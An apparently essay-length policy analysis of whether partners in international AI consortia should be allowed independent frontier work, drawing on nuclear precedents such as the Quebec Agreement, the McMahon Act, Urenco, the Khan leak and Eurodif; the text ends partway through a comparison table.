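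In the middle column, access is linked to contributions, so a partner that pools half of its computing power gets half of the benefit from the joint model. Pooling is then the better choice whatever the other partner does. Abecassis and colleagues similarly propose scaling members' licensing rights and access with their contributions. The rule works only while the joint body controls access, because it cannot take back half of a model that a partner has already copied. A fine would also remove the incentive to hold back if it were larger than the one unit a partner gains by doing so in this example.

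The last column reflects Leicht's view that only a very large project produces anything useful. In this case, each partner wants to pool if it trusts the other to do the same, and to hold back if it does not. Partners therefore mainly need assurance that the others will contribute, and the agreement can provide it by making contributions due only once every partner has irrevocably committed its own.

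The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and most doubts about consortia concern this number. If bureaucracy pushed it below 0.5, a pooled unit would create less than 1 in total, and the two partners would be better off working separately. If it rose above 1, perhaps because the national programmes were weak, partners would pool without any rule. A consortium could estimate the value by giving the joint laboratory and a national team the same task and the same number of GPU-hours.

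### Whether independent work makes breakout easier

In a breakout, a partner uses joint knowledge or equipment to get ahead of the others on its own. A partner with 20,000 H100s would need four years to train a model with 10^27 FLOP from scratch. If it left with a copy of the joint model's weights, it could train that model with another 10^26 FLOP in less than five months. Doubling its chips would only cut the time to train from scratch to two years, so access to the weights matters more than the number of chips a partner keeps.

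Staff also take know-how with them when they leave. Leicht compares hiring from rival laboratories to a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, and a partner with its own laboratory has jobs for staff who return home. The partner could also use the joint model to write code and run experiments for its own project.

In an American-led project, the United States is the member best placed to break out. Half of the computing power in Forethought's plan would be on American territory, so Forethought would give the leaders of every founding state access to shut-off switches and, if technically feasible, divide the encrypted weights so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Banning a laboratory in Canada or the Netherlands would not reduce this risk. In a consortium of mid-sized states, a partner that broke out would probably still trail the American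 companies, and the main damage would be commercial, because the other partners would have helped pay for a competitor.

Supporters of MAGIC would reply that any second developer is dangerous if it saves time by neglecting safety. This objection is strong if training itself can cause a catastrophe, but much weaker for the kind of research EFAI plans.

A consortium could measure the risk with an exercise on one of its older models. It would give a team only the documents, staff, model access and chips that a departing partner would have, and see how long the team took to match that model.

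### Whether it strengthens weaker partners

A state that can manage alone can ask for better terms. In the standard Nash bargaining model, each side gets what it could achieve alone plus half of the extra value from cooperation. Suppose a joint project is worth 10 and the larger partner could achieve 6 alone. A smaller partner with no alternative gets 2. If the smaller partner could achieve 2 with its own programme, it gets 3. The programme improves its terms by 1, so a programme that costs more than 1 is a poor investment if its only use is as bargaining leverage.

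The threat also has to be credible. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States excluded them. Belfield thinks they could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip industries, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from countries such as France and Canada. But he calls this very much a second-best option and doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection.

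Control of the chip supply probably gives allies more leverage than a national AI model that lags behind the leading ones. The Netherlands, for example, would keep the influence it has through ASML even if it had no language model of its own.

Luxembourg has neither ASML nor a large AI developer. A general right to independent work would mostly benefit France and Germany, so Luxembourg might be safer with limits that applied to every partner. EFAI's statutes, when they appear, will provide some evidence of whether independent programmes improve a partner's position. They probably do if the statutes give states with strong developers more votes or better licences than their contributions justify.

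### Whether a ban would keep states out

Seven states have launched EFAI with no announced limit on their independent work, and none of them has joined an exclusive AI project. This only weakly supports the case for allowing parallel work, because nobody offered the seven an exclusive project and their commitments to EFAI are still tentative.

A state's reaction to being asked to stop independent frontier work would probably depend on what it would have to close. A French government could hardly agree to stop while Mistral and ASML are preparing to build new computing capacity. A state without its own developer would give up much less.

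Forethought and Belfield would also put those who stay out at a disadvantage. Forethought would exclude countries from AI-related trade if they trained models above the limit without permission, and Belfield would direct the best chips to the joint project. Both measures would require cooperation from the United States and the main chip suppliers. A European consortium could not use them, because its members depend on American chips.

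Governments that fear very powerful AI could be more willing to accept limits. Forethought argues that states would agree to things that look impossible now if they expected AI to overtake human abilities soon. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, in which case sharing costs would be a stronger reason to join a consortium.

Before they settle the text, drafters could send prospective members two versions of the agreement, one with free independent work and a smaller access share, the other with limits and a larger share, and ask which they would sign. They could also follow Belfield's sequence and let members keep their programmes until the joint model reaches an agreed level of performance. More states would probably accept a limit that starts later, but a partner whose own programme is doing well by then will have the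 most reason to refuse to comply. The original agreement should therefore specify the performance test, who carries it out and what members must stop doing once the joint model passes.

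## Precedent: the American, British and Canadian atomic partnership

The United States, Britain and Canada developed the first atomic bombs together during the Second World War. Their agreement regulated the use of the bomb, the sharing of information and future commercial rights, but it had no rule on whether Britain could build its own bombs. The partners argued about this until 1958. Britain had stopped most of its independent work and sent scientists to American laboratories, and it wanted to resume that work after the war.

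### How exchange broke down in 1942

In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, set out the steps needed to make a uranium bomb. American research was less urgent, and that October President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead and misjudged what they could afford. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned him that Britain would be at the Americans' mercy if they owned the only uranium plant.

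Within a year, Britain was asking for the partnership it had turned down. The Americans had started the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the early British research "a dwindling asset".

Roosevelt had less reason to agree. In December 1942 he approved a rule that the Americans would share only what Britain could use during the war, even if this slowed their own project. Britain could not build large plants before the war ended, so the rule cut it off from much of the most valuable work, including bomb design and the production of heavy water, which some reactors need. American officials also suspected that Britain wanted plant designs for its post-war industry, and their suspicion was stronger because an executive of the chemical company ICI ran the British project.

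### The terms of the Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff on 19 August 1943 with the secret *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent. Britain therefore had a veto over a weapon that American taxpayers were paying for. The U.S. State Department later noted that the Americans needed British agreement before they could use the bomb on Japan, and Britain gave it in July 1945. Defense Secretary Forrestal recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett later attributed the veto partly to a British fear of reprisals if America used the bomb in Europe.

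The third clause barred either country from giving information to third parties without the other's consent. It made no exception for promises either country had already made.

The fourth clause covered profits after the war. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, the President would decide how Britain could share in any industrial or commercial benefit. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the President considered fair. The clause did not forbid British plants, but it set no standard that a British government could invoke, named no arbitrator and had no end date. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that the partners planned in December 1945 to replace the whole agreement, including this clause. They never signed the replacement, so the clause formally remained in force until 1948.

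The agreement's last clause created the Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. It had an even number of members and no voting rule, so it would have to refer any deadlock to the governments.

The partners shared information under three rules. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could see everything. Scientists shared their research fully with colleagues in the other country who worked on the same problem. For large plants, the committee could approve special arrangements for sharing information if these would help complete the project "at the earliest moment". Once the bombs worked, this last rule gave Britain no clear right to plant designs.

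Canada did not sign the agreement, although it supplied uranium, heavy water and a site for a laboratory. According to a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), Churchill proposed to Prime Minister Mackenzie King eight days before the signing that a Canadian sit on the committee. He sent King a copy of the agreement afterwards. Canada could speak in the committee but had no veto over the bomb.

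### The Montreal laboratory and the French scientists

The joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal designed heavy-water reactors. Britain moved a research team there from Cambridge around the end of 1942, just as the Americans were restricting exchange, so for much of 1943 the laboratory lacked the heavy water and American data it needed. The Combined Policy Committee approved a reactor in Canada in April 1944, but the Americans still withheld their methods for extracting plutonium, so the Montreal chemists developed their own. In September 1945, a small test reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, became the first reactor to run outside the United States.

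Several of the laboratory's leading scientists were French. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had worked in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and escaped to Britain in 1940 with almost all the world's heavy water. The Paris group had filed patents on nuclear energy in 1939. Those patents were background knowledge, meaning knowledge a partner brings into a joint programme, and Britain had recognised French rights in them in an arrangement with the scientists.

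The Americans had not agreed to that arrangement, and the disclosure clause prevented Britain from telling France what had become of the work. In July 1944 three French members of the laboratory privately told General de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa. After the liberation of Paris, Halban went to France with British approval and described some of the work to Joliot-Curie. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, considered this a breach of the Quebec Agreement, and Halban had to leave the project.

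The clause delayed the spread of knowledge to France but could not stop it. Kowarski and the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had also worked in Montreal, returned to France after the war and helped build the first French reactor, which started in 1948. They remembered how the work was done, so they did not need stolen documents.

### Buying uranium together

In June 1944 the partners set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium abroad. Groves chaired it, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he aimed to control the world market in uranium ore.

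The richest known uranium deposit was in the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) sets out an agreement to supply the trust with ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The agreement also gave the United States and Britain first refusal on all further uranium and thorium from the Congo until ten years after the contract for that ore was completed.

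Belgium could keep reasonable quantities of ore for research and industry, but it needed American and British agreement to use that ore to produce energy. In return, the two governments promised to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they used the ore for commercial energy. The promise was vague, and by 1948 the arrangement had become hard to defend in Belgium. American officials then considered talks on radioisotopes, radioactive materials useful in medicine and research, mainly to strengthen Spaak's position at home.

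In December 1945 the Combined Policy Committee confirmed that the trust should try to control every ore deposit in the world. Groves told the meeting that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The trust secured the partners' own supplies, but the Soviet Union found enough ore at home and in Eastern Europe to build a bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

The trust also had to divide the ore between its owners. During the war it went to American plants, because no others existed. In July 1946 the partners agreed to split new supplies equally, although Britain still had no plant that could use them. Arneson reports in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum written for a later summit, that Britain consequently accumulated far more ore than it needed while the American programme ran short. By late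 1947 Britain had about 3,250 tons of uranium, which was its main source of bargaining power.

### The quarrel over "full and effective cooperation"

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for both military and commercial purposes, until both sides decided to end it (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Britain thought this had protected its post-war position, but Brown relates that Roosevelt told no one in his government about it. After he died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy, which someone had filed among his naval aide's papers.

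President Truman, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a new memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months, Truman and Attlee disagreed about what that meant. Attlee wanted information on how to build and run large plants. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, Truman quotes his reply of April 1946 that he would not have signed if anyone had told him the phrase covered such information.

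Attlee answered in June that Britain had let the Americans build the plants during the war because it believed it would have free access to the results, and had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines. He added that the Americans were happy to go on sharing raw materials, where they gained most.

Truman read the Quebec Agreement more accurately, since it promised plant information only for the wartime project. Attlee's argument was fairer, because Britain had given up building its own plants for the joint effort. He could have pointed to a firmer commitment if the partners had written down in 1943 what Britain would receive in return after the war. Both leaders' accounts need some caution, since they come mainly from American records. *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history of the American programme, was based on classified files, and government officials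 could change its text.

American officials had other objections to British plants. They did not want to help build plutonium reactors in Britain because it would be exposed to attack in a future war. They also argued that the United Nations Charter would require the partners to register a new agreement, which would make it public while the partners were asking the world to accept international control of atomic energy.

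Canada stayed out of the argument. Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support his interpretation, but the Canadian embassy replied only that Canada had given the Americans full information on Chalk River. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, saw this as a way to avoid taking a position. An American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River and could see everything there. Canada thus kept an independent programme without a similar dispute, but it was not trying to build a bomb.

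### The McMahon Act

Congress settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. After the public learned in February 1946 of a Soviet spy network in Canada, Congress became more cautious and changed the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information to one on its "control". The final law made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, and allowed the death penalty in the gravest cases.

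Most members of Congress did not know that they were overriding a promise. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that Congress first learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he would not have passed the law if he had known about the agreement. Leaders had kept the agreement secret to protect the bomb, so it had no defenders in Congress when the law was passed.

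The loss of exchange slowed Britain down but did not stop it. In early 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins visited Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, with a list of requests. According to Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Makins said that Britain and Canada had run into 12 to 14 specific technical obstacles, none of which threatened the main work, though some could delay particular operations by six months or more. He suggested that the Americans could still share anything they had discovered before the Act, but Acheson saw no legal basis for this. Makins also asked Washington to state that it did not object to the British programme, since many people thought the American attitude was "cool, if not hostile".

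### Britain's bomb and the bargain of 1948

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The end of exchange with the United States was only one reason for the decision. British officials had started planning plutonium production in September 1945, eleven months before the McMahon Act. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, described the decision as almost instinctive in a country that still considered itself a great power. Britain might therefore have built a bomb even with better American cooperation, though perhaps in a different way.

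By then the Americans wanted the British ore, and senators who had just learned of the British veto wanted to end it. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record Lovett's advice against making Marshall Plan aid conditional on uranium, because no British government would give up such an asset for dollars. Senator Arthur Vandenberg nevertheless told Lovett that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed.

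The three governments reached a settlement, called the modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948. They recorded it as minutes of the Combined Policy Committee so that the Senate did not have to ratify it. Its main terms were:

- The Quebec Agreement ended, including the British veto over the bomb and the President's control over British commercial use.
- The United States received the Congo's entire uranium production for two years and 250 tons that were already on their way to Britain.
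- Britain kept enough ore for its own operations and released most of the rest if American reserves ran low.
- The partners exchanged information in nine agreed areas, as far as their national laws allowed.

Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a sceptical congressional committee that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor". He had reason to make the bargain sound good to them. Still, the British negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their stockpile, and they gave way. In exchange they gained freedom for their commercial programme and modest technical help in areas such as health and safety.

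The British public knew nothing of this. In March 1951, a speaker in Parliament still argued that the wartime agreement gave Britain a right to be consulted over the use of atomic bombs (Hansard, 1951). The government published the Quebec Agreement in 1954, in a paper listed under UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

When American scientists visited Britain in mid-1948, they concluded that its plutonium was meant for weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) show a calm reaction. Lovett said the Americans had never assumed that Britain would not make bombs. The members continued the existing exchange, took no steps to expand it and discussed whether Britain might be persuaded to store its bombs in Canada.

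After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the partners came close to a different arrangement. The Americans offered to supply Britain with bombs if it cut back its own programme. Britain rejected complete dependence but was willing to limit its work in return for American weapons. Some American officials and senators opposed this, and the talks collapsed in February 1950 after police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, for spying. Closing Britain's independent programme would not have prevented the leak, because Fuchs had collected his most important secrets in the joint programme at Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory.

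### Whether the British bomb restored the partnership

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and regained broad access to American weapon designs through the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958. This sequence only partly supports the conclusion politicians often draw, that the independent programme won Britain back its place in the partnership.

| Date | State of the British programme | American response |
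|---|---|---|
| April 1946 | Plans for large reactors | Refuses to share plant designs |
| July 1948 | Plutonium production for weapons under way | Continues the existing exchange but does not expand it |
| October 1952 | First atomic test | No wider exchange |
| 1954 | Decision to build a hydrogen bomb | Relaxes the law, with little practical benefit for Britain |
| Summer 1956 | First bombers with atomic weapons enter service | Air Force agrees to share some targeting plans |
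| October 1957 | First fully successful hydrogen bomb test still two weeks away | Eisenhower promises closer collaboration |
| July 1958 | Successful hydrogen bomb tests | Signs the Mutual Defence Agreement |

Britain's 1952 test achieved little by itself. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device a month later, which left Britain behind again. Churchill had also failed to persuade Truman by reminding him of Britain's wartime contribution.

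The change in 1957 followed the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik on 4 October, which made Americans fear that Soviet missiles could reach them. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that they pool their efforts, and Eisenhower agreed when they met three weeks after the launch. Sputnik explains the timing better than Britain's own weapons work does, although American leaders may have thought Britain's hydrogen bomb was further along than it was, because Britain had publicly presented its tests of May and June 1957 as a success.

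America's need for bases was a longer-standing reason for cooperation. American bombers had been stationed in Britain since 1948, and in 1956 the two countries tentatively agreed to place American Thor missiles there. Britain's location would have been just as useful for this if Britain had no bomb. Shared intelligence on Soviet nuclear work also kept officials in contact, but this had gone on in some form since the 1940s, so it cannot explain why Washington changed its policy in 1957.

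Britain's independent programme did affect the terms of cooperation. An ally needed its own bomb to gain full access, though having one was not enough. When Congress amended the law in 1958, it allowed the government to share sensitive weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified. France tested a bomb in 1960 but did not receive comparable help, because American leaders trusted it less and saw less advantage in an exchange.

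Britain also used a great deal of scarce money and skilled labour to solve problems that American engineers had already solved. Once it had access to American designs, it used them for its next warheads and later bought American missiles, giving up part of the independence that had qualified it for the exchange.

### Where AI differs

The American government owned the wartime plants and what they produced, although private companies ran many of them, so Roosevelt could promise to share the results. Today's leading models belong to companies. The government can stop a company from exporting a model, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would have to buy rights or compel the company by law before giving an ally the weights. A contract that also binds the developer would therefore protect a partner better than a president's promise.

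Model weights are also far easier to transfer than the ability to make a bomb. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after its 1947 decision to make a bomb because it first had to build reactors and a plutonium plant. A partner that received the weights could run the model the same day, and a modern McMahon Act could cut it off only from later models. This strengthens a smaller partner's position once it has the weights, but gives the leader more reason to withhold them.

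Uranium is more like chips, since both are scarce inputs from few suppliers. But unlike chips, stockpiled uranium keeps its value for decades, so Britain could bargain with ore it had not yet used.

The commercial clause of the Quebec Agreement cost Britain little because its first nuclear power station opened in 1956, eight years after the clause had ended. A similar clause for AI would cost partners much more, because companies can sell access to a model as soon as they finish it. Partners with their own AI companies would be unlikely to let another country's leader control those profits.

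The greatest difference is that AI changes much faster than atomic weapons did. The bomb that Britain tested in 1952 resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki seven years earlier, but was still formidable. A language model from 2019 could barely write a coherent page. Britain was excluded for twelve years, from 1946 to 1958. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of newly sold chips would grow about 60,000-fold in that time. Britain could stop its independent work, restart it after the war and still produce something that its ally respected. An AI partner that closed its laboratory and reopened it only after being cut off would probably be too far behind for its work to interest the leader.

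## Precedent: shared uranium enrichment in Europe

While Britain was trying to regain access to American bomb designs, its neighbours on the continent were arguing about uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a richer and a poorer part, and engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), much as AI developers count GPU-hours. The same technology can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and by the time uranium is rich enough for a reactor, the plant has done roughly three-quarters of the work that a bomb requires. A partner that diverts fuel therefore has a long head start, like a partner that leaves an AI consortium with the base model. Because enrichment is expensive and has both civilian and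 military uses, it is the closest nuclear parallel to a shared training cluster.

### Euratom's exemption for defence

In March 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). France had also proposed that the six build an enrichment plant together. CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant* dates the proposal to December 1956, a few weeks after the United States confirmed it would sell the six enriched uranium cheaply. By May 1957 only France still wanted to start building. According to CVCE, the other five thought American prices would keep the plant from ever making a profit, and feared political problems. Governments now face much the same choice when they compare the cost of a joint AI model with the price of an American one.

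Euratom's members shared a supply system and inspections, but not an enrichment plant. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the Community to ensure a regular and equitable supply of ores and fuels, and gives it ownership of special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Under Article 77, the Commission checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. This rule doesn't forbid military use, because a state can declare it.

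Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts defence material from inspection. Ore and ordinary fuel stay under inspection until a state starts processing them specially for defence. The exemption covers that processing and continues while the finished material is in a military establishment. The Community owns only material under inspection, so exempt material remains national property. The article does not specify who may check when special processing begins, so a state with a weapons programme can largely decide this for itself.

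According to *Tricastin Nuclear Site*, France chose Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley for a military enrichment plant, and its atomic energy commission, the CEA, set up the site in 1961. France owned the plant alone, and the other five Euratom members had no share in its output. In a report, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1963) considered the possibility that West Germany might help pay for the plant and warned of a Franco-German military alliance, but West Germany did not join. The argument over a joint plant therefore ended with France building a national one, and Euratom continued alongside it. Pierrelatte also gave France a working enrichment process, which it later used in a consortium that it led.

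### What the Treaty of Almelo says about independent work

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each developed gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium atoms outwards. On 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to combine this work. The treaty entered into force on 19 July 1971, and its full text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each state, or a company it nominated, could take an equal stake in the joint enterprises, which became Urenco.

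The treaty's main rules on independent work are:

- **Commercial enrichment.** No partner may enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges except through the collaboration.
- **New commercial research.** A partner must first offer a new research programme to the joint enterprise, which has four months to accept. If it declines, the partner may go ahead alone, but it must offer the results on fair and reasonable terms, with another four months for an answer, before it uses them.
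- **Partners' information.** A partner may use what it learns from the others only for the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise.

The list does not include noncommercial research, so the partners remained free to pursue it independently. The treaty also makes independent plants less necessary. If customers in one partner state want more enriched uranium than Urenco plans to produce, Urenco must expand its capacity, provided that the state or its companies supply any money the others will not. An AI consortium could offer a similar right to a partner that wants more GPU-hours than its access share provides.

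The restrictions on military use differ by partner. All three promised that nothing from the collaboration would help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire a bomb, and defined such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. This covered West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952. The joint enterprises may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs for anyone, including Britain. On this wording, however, Britain could have run a military centrifuge programme in its own plant with its own knowledge. Euratom's treaty exempts defence explicitly, while the exemption in the Treaty of Almelo has to be inferred from the 1967 date and the word "commercial".

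A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises Urenco and takes every decision unanimously. It must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of joint knowledge, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries. Partners could give a year's notice of withdrawal only after the treaty had been in force for ten years. Their duties on secrecy and weapons would continue after they left.

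Urenco's capacity grew from about 460,000 SWU a year, according to the British government in Hansard (1980), to 16.9 million at the end of 2012. By then the company supplied nearly 30% of the world market, the Carnegie Endowment reports, and had a plant in each partner state, at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany.

### The quarrel over fuel for Brazil

In the late 1970s Urenco had a contract to supply two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its spent fuel would contain plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The Dutch government wanted strict control over the storage of this plutonium, while Britain and West Germany were content with less. According to Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*, Brazil agreed in January 1978 to store the plutonium under international rules if these existed in time, and otherwise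 under rules to be agreed with the three governments.

The Dutch parliament refused to accept this. The CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported in February that parliament had approved a larger plant at Almelo but demanded firmer storage rules by 1981. It also wanted any new customer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. The treaty required Dutch consent to exports even from the British plant, but according to the CIA, the Dutch knew they had little leverage. Their partners were willing to supply Brazil without them and could have claimed enormous damages if parliament had blocked the expansion. Some West German businessmen hoped for a refusal, which would have given them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau.

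Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, also had a veto, but he told parliament in March that there was no need to use it (Hansard, 1978). The CIA expected Britain and West Germany to go ahead alone, even if this destroyed Urenco. They did not have to, because the notes of 4 September (reproduced in the Dutch government's *Levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië*, 1978) let Dutch exports proceed. West Germany promised to obtain Dutch agreement before allowing Brazil to re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands, or any nuclear material made from it.

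The Dutch thus gained a say over later movements of uranium from their own plant, but the notes gave them none over fuel from Capenhurst. Their veto gave them less leverage than the treaty suggests because the others could enrich uranium without them. It still gave them some, since both sides preferred compromising to losing a profitable company.

### How Khan obtained centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Within a week he visited the plant at Almelo without clearance but with his employer's consent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, he spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, had access to the production area and took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them. He also asked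 colleagues to photograph drawings. In 1975 he lost his place on the centrifuge project because of security concerns and returned to Pakistan.

The partners already had rules for preventing and reporting leaks. Nationals of countries outside the partnership needed the Joint Committee's approval to see confidential information, and an annex to the treaty required a partner to report a suspected leak without delay. In Hansard (1979), the junior energy minister Norman Lamont said that the Dutch had not sought approval for Khan, had not reported his departure and had told the committee about the breach only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after press coverage, and received it in October. The same annex left investigation and prosecution entirely to the country where the leak had happened, so Britain and West Germany could do little except press the Dutch for answers.

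The delay gave Pakistan time to buy 6,200 steel tubes, as well as inverters, which supply centrifuges with electricity at the right frequency. Britain did not control exports of this kind of inverter until November 1978. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell argued that officials would have become suspicious sooner if the Dutch had warned them. He was probably right, although inverters also have ordinary uses in factories.

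It is less clear when the Dutch themselves grew suspicious. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology, Dutch intelligence was watching Khan soon after he was hired, but the British file records no grounds for suspicion before 1975. According to the file, officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, but vetting was not designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

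A secret Dutch report of 1979, quoted by Argos (2005), concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that Pakistan used the technology in its own programme and later helped Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* adds Libya and North Korea as apparent recipients. A Dutch court convicted Khan, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

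The collaboration continued despite this. The Dutch government expressed deep regret. The Joint Committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle but that the partners had to apply them properly, and it asked the three countries' security authorities for regular reports.

### Eurodif's single plant

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had also taken part in early talks with France about a joint plant. They left because they preferred centrifuges to the French process, gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through barriers with tiny pores. France went ahead with Belgium, Italy and Spain, and Iran joined later. According to Genton's 1980 report to the French Senate, *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, the partners founded the company Eurodif in November 1973 and built one plant at Tricastin, next to Pierrelatte, from which each country could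 take enriched uranium in proportion to its share of the capital.

Iran held its share of Eurodif through Sofidif, a company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. The 1977 shares in the table come from FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, and the 1980 shares come from Genton. The totals for France and Iran include their portions of Sofidif's stake.

| Partner | Share in 1977 | Share in 1980 | Output at full capacity (million SWU a year) |
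|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43% | 51.5% | 5.6 |
| Italy | 25% | 16.25% | 1.8 |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| Spain | 11% | 11.1% | 1.2 |
| Iran | 10% | 10% | 1.1 |

Italy's reactor programme was late, and the country could not use all the uranium it was entitled to. The partners therefore negotiated a smaller stake for Italy, and France's share rose.

The choice of site caused more bitterness. Belgium and Italy had offered sites that were economically and technically as good as the French one or better, and Italy's tax terms were more generous. France won because the CEA had launched the project and owned the process. French companies then received 75% of the orders for the 15-billion-franc plant, a proportion far above France's share of the capital. Genton counts it as a further advantage that France, unlike its partners, did not have to accept the political risk of depending on a plant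 abroad.

The partners also knew little about the plant's technology because France kept the design of the barriers secret. This limited the danger of a leak like Khan's, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that partners without this knowledge could hardly judge proposals to invest in new technology. The governments did not settle the plant's tax exemptions and weapons safeguards until March 1980, when it was already delivering fuel. Italy at first refused to sign that agreement.

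### Iran's loan and its unused share

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the CEA $1 billion for the plant, and Iran gained the right to buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government initially had no interest in nuclear power. In June it told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its contracts, and it stopped its payments as a shareholder.

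Eurodif put its losses at more than 9 billion francs and went to arbitration. It also asked a French court to freeze the money that France's CEA owed Iran, and the court agreed in October. vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* gives the frozen sum as 9 billion francs.

The dispute soon extended to French hostages in Lebanon. French officials hoped a settlement would persuade Iran to help free them, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France repaid $330 million under a partial agreement in 1986 and had repaid a total of $630 million by September 1989, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). In July 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a final accord when Iran asked for enriched uranium as well. French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian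 Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* said France refused because Iran had no working nuclear power station and no obvious civilian need for the uranium.

Iran and France settled at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French companies received compensation for their cancelled contracts. Iran kept its 40% stake in Sofidif, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran's Position within EURODIF* (2007) confirms that the 1991 agreements gave Iran neither technology nor uranium. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions.

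Iran cites the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own enrichment plants. The evidence for this is mixed, because Iran broke the contract first, more than a year before its first delivery was due. France argued in 1991 that the contract had expired in 1990. Even so, Iran helped pay for the plant and never received any fuel from it, which shows that a share of output is worth little once the host state objects to the owner.

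### Several plants or one

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Where the plants are | One in each partner state | One in France |
| Who knows the technology | All three partners | France |
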